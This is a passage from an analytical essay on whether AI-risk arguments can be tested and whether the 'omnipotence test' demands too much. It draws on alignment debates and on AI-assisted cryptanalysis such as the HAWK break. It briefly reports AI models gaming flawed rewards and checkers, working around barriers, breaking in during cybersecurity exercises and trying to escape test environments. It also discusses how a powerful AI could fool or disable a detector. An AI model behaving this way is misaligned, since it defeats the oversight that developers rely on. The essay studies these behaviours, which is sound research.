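Conditional predictions can fail. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever took a shortcut on Gray Swan's tests. If the model's proxy were the task score, and it could find the shortcuts, this result would count against the theory. A proponent can reply that Astra must be pursuing something other than the score. That may well be true, but someone who names the proxy only after seeing the behavior can explain any result, so they have to name it beforehand to make a real prediction.

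### Thresholds, forecasts and design rules

The case has three parts, which differ greatly in how open they are to the charge of unfalsifiability. The claim that thresholds exist is testable, and Pan and colleagues' simulations have already supported it, with four of nine flawed rewards producing a sudden drop. Researchers don't yet know how common thresholds are, but they could repeat the experiment with hundreds of flawed rewards chosen before anyone knew the results. If a much smaller share produced a sudden drop, that would be a reason to worry less.

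The claim that a given future system will cross a threshold is harder to test, usually because nobody says where the threshold is. Suppose a proponent gives even odds that a model family has a threshold and, if it does, thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next six tenfold increases in search power. Three increases without a failure would lower the chance that a threshold exists from 50% to 33%, and five would lower it to 14%. If the proponent says only that the threshold is somewhere further on, no number of increases without a failure need lower that chance, so the claim is testable only if the proponent commits to a range.

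The omnipotence test is a design rule, so it can be judged by whether it is useful, not whether it is true. It wouldn't be refuted if nobody ever built an omnipotent AI, just as an engineer's safety margin isn't refuted if a bridge never carries ten times its normal load. People can still collect evidence about whether the rule works. Reviewers could apply it to a set of designs without knowing how they performed, and experimenters could then strengthen each system and see whether the designs that failed the review did more harm than those that passed. The rule wouldn't help much in choosing between designs if it rejected all of them. It would probably have rejected all nine of Pan and colleagues' rewards, although four did no harm as the networks grew.

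### Observations that would count

For the weak-optimizer argument, the following observations should change people's confidence. Some evidence on each already exists.

| Observation | Confidence should | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| With the same flawed proxy, failures keep falling as search power grows a thousandfold or more | fall | Mixed; larger models exploited some proxies less and others more |
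| A fix made for one generation still works after a large gain in capability | fall | Some improvement in newer Claude models, though they also recognize tests more often |
| Milder failures reliably come early enough for developers to prevent severe ones | fall | Mild failures came before the Claude break-ins, but checks missed how severe the problem was |
| A system with a long clean record turns harmful soon after it gains a new kind of strategy | rise | Seen in simulated traffic |
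| Developers block one exploit after another, and stronger models keep finding close variants | rise | Models often work around barriers, but newer ones do so less in some tests |

The first observation would be the most informative, because the exploit model makes a definite prediction about it. If one option in a million is an exploit, increasing the search from a thousand options to a million raises the chance of finding one from 0.1% to 63%. A failure rate that fell over the same range would rule out exploits of that kind, at least among the strategies searched. It would be weaker evidence about strategies that require a new ability, so experimenters would also have to add new tools and knowledge.

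An AI that was hiding its aims could produce all three of the reassuring observations on purpose, so evidence about a treacherous turn has to come from inside the model. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* suggests that researchers might refute a claim of hidden deception if they fully understood a model's internal workings, but calls this a very high bar. It also notes that a pessimist could still say that future AIs will be built differently. The weak-optimizer argument is easier to test than the treacherous-turn argument because an honest optimizer does not try to distort the results.

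### Have proponents accepted any tests in advance?

The argument's defenders have accepted some ways it could be wrong, mostly in general terms. S.K. names three ways the argument in the book could fail: extremely powerful AIs might be impossible, people might find it easy to align them by testing beforehand, or alignment might transfer easily from weaker systems to stronger ones. The third would mean that fixes hold after a large gain in capability, but S.K. doesn't say how many successful transfers would be enough. In the discussion of MIRI's strategy, another commenter predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could turn out false, but many optimists would make it too, so testing it would do little to show which side is right.

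Attempts to arrange bets have gone poorly. A comment on the forum page of Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, describes a failed attempt to agree on a bet with Soares. Christiano had also tried to get Yudkowsky to bet, but according to the comment this produced little more than a wager on how soon AI would solve a mathematical olympiad challenge. That wager tests how fast AI improves, and its outcome would be almost no evidence about whether a stronger AI would turn harmful.

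Part of the difficulty is practical, since nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. The optimist has to pay at the start and be repaid with a profit if the world survives. In the comments on the reposted Mechanize essay, two people tried to negotiate such a bet. The optimist expected investments to grow 7.5% a year after inflation, which would nearly double the money by 2035, and put the chance of being repaid at 75%. On those assumptions, the other side would have to return more than two and a half times the original sum to make the bet worthwhile. They agreed to postpone the matter without settling anything.

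Bets about what happens before a catastrophe avoid this problem, because both sides will still be around to settle them. *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposes a public version in which an AI company stakes its reputation on a claim about how well it can control its systems. The claim would have to be testable, bear strongly on whether extreme precautions are necessary, be clear enough that a failure would change public opinion, and be one a company would agree to make. The post leaves finding such a claim as an open problem.

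## Does the omnipotence test demand too much?

On a strict reading, every current language model fails the omnipotence test, and so do several designs meant to keep stronger AIs safe. Either all these systems have serious flaws or the standard is too high. Christiano raised the second possibility in a comment on Arbital's page about the test.

### When one part gets ahead

Christiano asked about a system with many parts, or a world with many AIs, in which one part or AI suddenly knows everything and the others don't. He thought safety in that case would be nice to have but "pretty ambitious". He doubted it mattered much, because by then AIs would be designing other AIs, and he didn't expect them to overlook a huge gap in power.

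He expected the reply that if a large enough gap would cause a failure, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. He didn't find this reply compelling when people can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be.

Suppose one part of an AI proposes plans, and another checks them but misses one flawed plan in 1,000. If the proposer can search 10 flawed plans for one the checker would miss, it has a 1% chance of finding one. With 100 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. A designer who accepts a 1% risk can therefore set a limit on the proposer's strength without considering omnipotence.

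Christiano's answer works only if the miss rate is right. Testers would measure it on flawed plans they already had, but a stronger proposer may think of kinds of flaw that none of those plans contain, and the checker might miss most of them. The answer is therefore good for a proposer that produces more plans of familiar kinds, but much weaker for one that invents new kinds.

Yudkowsky's answer was to have the AI detect such a gap and fail safely. But the detector is also part of the AI. If the proposer became omnipotent and aimed to get a plan through, it could fool or disable any detector that hadn't gained the same power. Designers who rely on the detector assume that it will detect the gap while it is still modest, which is the kind of assumption Christiano was defending. Otherwise, they need a proposer that doesn't aim to get around the detector, and safety then depends on the proposer's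 aims.

A later commenter noted that Christiano had only called a huge gap unlikely, not safe. This makes no difference under the literal test, because designers aren't allowed to rely on guesses about how much power an AI will gain. In ordinary engineering, calling the gap unlikely is a reasonable answer if designers state their guess.

### The cost of exotic failures

Christiano made a broader complaint under Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset. He wrote that all existing approaches to controlling AI had serious problems. Some looked fatal in practice, for instance because an approach would make AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run, or would work only if AI development took an unlikely course. Others were troubling mainly from a security expert's viewpoint. Time spent on one kind of problem can't be spent on the other, so he saw a choice between "failing because of X" and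 "failing because of Y".

Suppose a practical problem has a 40% chance of ruining a project and an exotic flaw has an independent 10% chance. The project then has a 54% chance of success. If a year's work can halve either risk, halving the practical one raises the chance of success to 72%, while halving the exotic one raises it only to 57%.

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might put the risk from the exotic flaw at 90%. The chance of success is then 6%. A year's work on the practical problem raises it to 8%, while the same year spent on the exotic flaw raises it to 33%. When the work is equally effective on both, it should always go to the more likely failure. The disagreement is therefore about how likely each failure is, which the omnipotence test does not estimate.

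Christiano said that to change his mind, proponents would have to show that projects are doomed without more work on exotic flaws, or that these flaws are more likely or easier to fix than the practical problems. He thought their attempts to show this relied mostly on AI becoming much more capable very quickly, which he found implausible. He planned to be fairly relaxed about exotic flaws at first and stricter once researchers understood which approaches could work. He guessed that the same strategy would have suited early cryptography, when the first task was to find any practical way to communicate in secret.

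Arbital accepts part of this objection. Someone who writes a word processor can reasonably leave an exotic bug alone until a customer complains. Code for space probes and nuclear reactor control rods needs stricter care, because a failure would be catastrophic and engineers can't wait for one before fixing the code. Few people would class a superintelligence with word processors, but many of the AI systems companies build today are closer to a word processor than to a reactor.

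The objection that the test takes too much work also applies much more to repairs than to the thought experiment. A team can work out in an afternoon that its pause button works only if the AI gains power slowly, and may then decide that other problems are more urgent. Taken literally, the test rules out that decision, because any harm the designers predict under unlimited power counts as a bug.

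### Is training an adversary?

In the same discussion, Christiano accepted the form of the security mindset that assumes a maximizer might maximize very well, which he found "intuitive and pretty defensible." Another form assumes that ordinary training may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it achieves something impressive, and he thought this much more speculative. The reply was that evolution selected only for reproductive success and yet produced humans, who want other things.

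Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, goes further and rejects the comparison with computer security for most work on giving AIs good values. A defense that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't lose effectiveness this way, because the training algorithm has no plans and won't adapt to defeat the method. Chatbots do face real adversaries in the people who try to trick them into misbehaving, but a chatbot isn't trying to trick itself.

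Pope also argues that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a rocket or a cipher. Engineers can swap neighboring layers, stitch two models together or double a model's size, and the result often still works. A rocket would explode if they doubled the size of its fuel tanks and changed nothing else.

Yudkowsky had already answered the point about adversaries in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In this dialogue, a fictional security expert named Coral says that the optimization matters more than the adversary. She imagines a program that accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Given a billion random inputs a second, the program would run without a failure until the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may still find one. Any process that selects for unusual states can also trigger the failure,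 with or without bad intentions.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates the two issues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), which he wrote after noticing that he had been confusing them. If a misaligned AI is looking for a way past ten human reviewers, blocking some of its strategies achieves very little, because it will use another. Training is different because it isn't designed to produce a misaligned AI. If half of the AIs that training might produce were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk depends on how common the misaligned ones are, so a few rare ones matter little.

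This supports Pope, but training favors whatever scores well, so the relevant share is that of bad AIs among those with high scores. A flawed reward can make that share very large. In the experiment on verifier errors, for example, after brief training the model exploited a faulty checker in almost every answer. Nothing in that process was hostile, and the omnipotence test doesn't assume hostility either, since the smile-maximizer wishes nobody harm.

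Pope's figure of 99% raises another difficulty, because developers train many AIs. If each of 20 powerful AIs had an independent 1% chance of bad values, the chance of at least one failure would be 18%. Pope suggests that developers could improve a 99% method by training several models and having them check each other. If failures were independent, two models would both go wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But models trained in the same way on the same data may well fail together. Coral makes a similar point about protecting a password file with seven hidden keys, since a thief who has read two of them has probably found a way to read the rest.

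Pope's best argument against the literal test is that people would fail it too. He claims that even the most moral person would act badly under some conditions, such as extreme pain or starvation. We don't conclude that everyone has bad values, because people try to stay out of such situations. Similarly, an AI that knows some inputs could break its values may try to avoid them, and Pope thinks this is far easier to achieve than perfect robustness.

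This argument counts against demanding perfect behavior, but the omnipotence test can accommodate it, because an AI that recognized sudden unlimited power as a threat to its own judgment, and stopped to ask, would be failing safely. Pope and Yudkowsky agree more here than the title of Pope's essay suggests. Both want to avoid creating hostile AIs, and they disagree mainly about how hard that is.

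### A test that everything fails

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models. In realistic trials, one tries to escape its test environment in half of its runs and the other in one run in a thousand. If nobody can be sure what either would do with unlimited power, both fail a strict omnipotence test, whatever else is true of them, so the result doesn't help the developer choose. This is a decisive objection to using the test only to pass or fail designs.

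However, designs fail for different reasons, and those reasons can help rank them. Arbital advises people defending a safety plan to flag the premises their defense depends on. The omnipotence test exposes such a premise for several designs.

| Design | Premise on which safety rests | Can people check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a sealed test environment | The AI has no internet access | Yes, by testing the connection |
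| Quantilizer | Exploits are rare among the actions people would take | Partly, by sampling those actions |
| Pause button | The AI gains power more slowly than people react | Partly, from the speed of earlier gains |
| Hudson's shutdown method | Disabling shutdown requests costs the AI something | In a simulation, but hardly in the real world |
| List of penalties | Designers have thought of every bad strategy | No |

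By this measure the list of penalties is the worst design. The ranking uses the omnipotence test only to find the premises, and people still have to judge how likely each premise is to hold. They would also like to know how much power is needed to break each design, which is how cryptographers compare ciphers.

### Ciphers and their limits

A 128-bit encryption key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Cryptographers accept that the standard ciphers are secure only against attackers with limited computing power, because an attacker with unlimited power would find the key immediately.

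The one-time pad, an encryption method, withstands unlimited computing power. It combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so calculation doesn't help. People rarely use this method because they must first share a secret key as long as everything they intend to send. Even the one-time pad is useless against an attacker who knows everything, including the key.

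Ordinary ciphers also rest on unproven premises. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only if factoring very large numbers is hard. Nobody has proved that it is hard for ordinary computers, and a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Arbital still accepts RSA as respectable, because there are at least mathematical arguments that factoring is hard, and arguments like these have sometimes turned out to be reliable. So cryptography, the field Yudkowsky holds up as a model, doesn't meet the standard of the omnipotence test.

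Such premises do fail. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were already available as a replacement. They rest on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

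### The HAWK signature scheme

A case from July 2026 shows how wrong expert estimates can be. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. It passed two rounds of expert review over two years, and in May 2026 the standards agency NIST advanced it to a third round because of its strong performance and simple arithmetic. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), NIST also encouraged further study of the mathematical problem on which HAWK's security rested, so experts had already flagged the assumption that later failed.

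Claude Mythos Preview developed the attack with one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One of the AI's parallel workers rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second worker then found a way to make it succeed.

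HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid until Mythos did. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can then recover the key by repeatedly finding the shortest step between points in a grid of *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, where *n* is the scheme's size. For the smallest version (*n* = 256), that is 129 dimensions. Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack.

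The attack still takes exponential time, but it cuts HAWK's effective key strength roughly in half. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same speed per step, 2⁶⁴ steps would have taken that server about 28,000 years.

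The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost strength, but it would also remove most of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Its designers withdrew it the next day. This is a good reply to Christiano's plan to get strict later, because a repair that is easy to make early in a design can defeat the design's purpose if it is made late.

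Supporters of the omnipotence test can point out that experts misjudged what an attacker could do by a factor of 67 million. A tenfold or thousandfold safety margin would not have helped. The attacker needed only a new idea, not more computing power, and nobody can easily put an upper limit on what new ideas make possible.

The case is at least as useful to critics of the omnipotence test. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the review was meant to find flaws before deployment. Because HAWK's designers had stated its strength as a number, everyone could see exactly how much it had lost. The omnipotence test would not have revealed the problem. An all-knowing attacker can forge a signature under any scheme, so HAWK and its rivals would all have failed the test in the same way.

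Cryptographers could also settle the matter quickly, since anyone could run the attack and check whether it recovered a key. Pope argues that alignment research has no such check. Yudkowsky's prediction of molecular smiley faces depends on beliefs about how powerful minds develop, and nobody can run a program to confirm those beliefs.

Even in cryptography, some reported breaks turn out to be wrong. A month before Anthropic's result, four researchers described a much faster attack on HAWK that relied on several unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent about two days implementing it with help from AI models. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8 and in none of 51 trials at size 16, and he traced the problem to one of the assumptions. If experts can be wrong about a fully specified scheme, designers can also wrongly conclude that an AI would do harm with unlimited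 power.

The comparison with ciphers is limited because people who design ciphers can't choose what their attackers want, whereas people who build an AI have some influence over its aims. Arbital says that security against a hostile superintelligence is unobtainable, and that people who had it could hardly know they did. Yudkowsky's solution is to build an AI that isn't an attacker, and the success of imperfect ciphers is no argument against that. But their success does show that people can safely rely on imperfect barriers for a long time if they know how strong the barriers are, which matters while nobody can verify an AI's aims.

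### Safety up to a stated level

A weaker standard would be to show that a system is safe up to a stated level of capability, with a margin to spare. Cryptographers estimate such margins for ciphers, many of which scramble a message by repeating the same steps for a number of rounds. They attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many rounds they can break. Anthropic reports new attacks by Mythos on several of these reduced versions.

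| Cipher | Rounds in the full version | Rounds attacked | Is the attack practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | No, it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages |
| LEA | 24 | 13 | Yes, it takes under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | Yes |

The best earlier attack on 13 rounds of LEA needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, far more than anyone could collect. The new attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages, but 11 more rounds still protect the full cipher. This large advance therefore reduced the safety margin without breaking anything in use.

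AI developers could do something similar by removing safeguards one at a time in a simulation and recording which removals the model exploits. They could then keep the real system well below the level at which failures begin. The one-in-a-million exploit model suggests that this need not reduce performance much. Cutting the search from 10,000 options to 100 makes an exploit a hundred times less likely, but lowers the average true value only from 2.8 to 2.5.

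As HAWK showed, such a margin covers more of the same search but not a new kind of strategy. Developers would have to measure the margin again whenever a system gained a new tool or ability.

### Relying on what a model cannot do

Many current arguments for the safety of AI models are of this limited kind. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one type, the inability argument, the developer tries to show that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Several large AI companies use the same idea in their safety frameworks when they list dangerous capabilities, test for them, and require stronger safeguards once a model has them.

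An inability argument fails the omnipotence test by definition, because it depends on the AI's lack of power. It can still be the best argument available for a weak model. Testers can observe whether a model succeeds at an attack, but they have no comparable way to observe what it would want if it were far more capable.

The work on AES shows how hard it is to establish that a model can't do something. At first, Claude hardly tried. It reported that it had found nothing because such a heavily studied cipher had no easy results left. In a few short messages, a researcher told it to stop looking for easy results and aim for something new. Three days later, it had an idea that eventually made the best attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have concluded that the model couldn't do this.

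Inability can also be short-lived. Anthropic says that within a single year, language models went from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A safety case based on inability therefore needs an expiry date, a margin, and a replacement for when the model becomes able to do the harm. The omnipotence test helps with planning the replacement, because applying it means considering what would keep people safe at that point.

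### When to assume the worst

Shlegeris argues that people have several different reasons for worst-case thinking and often mix them up. He largely agrees with Yudkowsky about AIs that work against their designers. It doesn't help that only a small fraction of such an AI's possible actions would be devastating, because the AI will look for those actions. He is less worried about an AI that uses unknown physics to escape from a disconnected computer during training. He expects it would instead wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, which they would do to make money.

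Many small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is likely to join the team that labels training data, but he suspects there are about a hundred dangers as plausible as that one. If each had a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 39%. This is a reason to work through a long list of ordinary failures rather than rely on a single thought experiment about unlimited power.

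Another reason depends on where work makes the most difference. Shlegeris suggests that the chance of a good outcome may follow an S-shaped curve as safety research advances, rising fastest when the odds are even. On a logistic curve, progress that adds one percentage point at even odds adds only about 0.04 points when the chance of success is 1% or 99%. People who expect things to go well should therefore prepare for worse cases than they expect. By the same reasoning, someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should plan for better cases than he expects, so he can't use this argument to defend the omnipotence test.

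The best-fitting reason for the test comes from cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is seldom true. A method that worked under that assumption would also work in easier cases, and if they found none, they would learn that people had to keep eavesdroppers away by other means. Designers can likewise start from the simple, pessimistic assumption that an AI is omnipotent. They may find a design that is safe at any level of power, or learn which limits on the AI's power they have to enforce.

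Yudkowsky's writing supports both a strict and a modest reading. Arbital's rule that designers should treat every predicted failure as a bug is strict. So is his statement in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* that an AI's code should never hurt people, however fast the AI turns out to improve. But he also writes there, more modestly, that designers needn't build in a risky assumption *if* they can find a design that is safe without it. Coral, for example, stores passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, so a thief who reads the file doesn't get the passwords. She still protects the file and doesn't consider the system perfectly secure.

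The omnipotence test is too demanding as a strict requirement, because it would forbid sensible trade-offs and reject nearly everything, including every cipher. These objections do little to weaken it as a question for designers, since asking it takes little effort and the answers differ from one design to the next. Pope's doubts apply to both the requirement and the question, because nobody can check the answer for a language model. He also recalls that classical theory led experts to wrongly expect very large neural networks to memorize their training data and fail on anything new. Designers who trusted a worst-case argument of that kind would have given up on the most successful method in the field.

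Garrabrant therefore seems right to use the test while conceding that people may have to rely on designs that aren't robust to scale. Designers who can't remove a limit can still write it down, check it regularly, and decide in advance what to do when it no longer holds. In the Claude cybersecurity exercises, checking the internet connection before each run would probably have shown that it was open.
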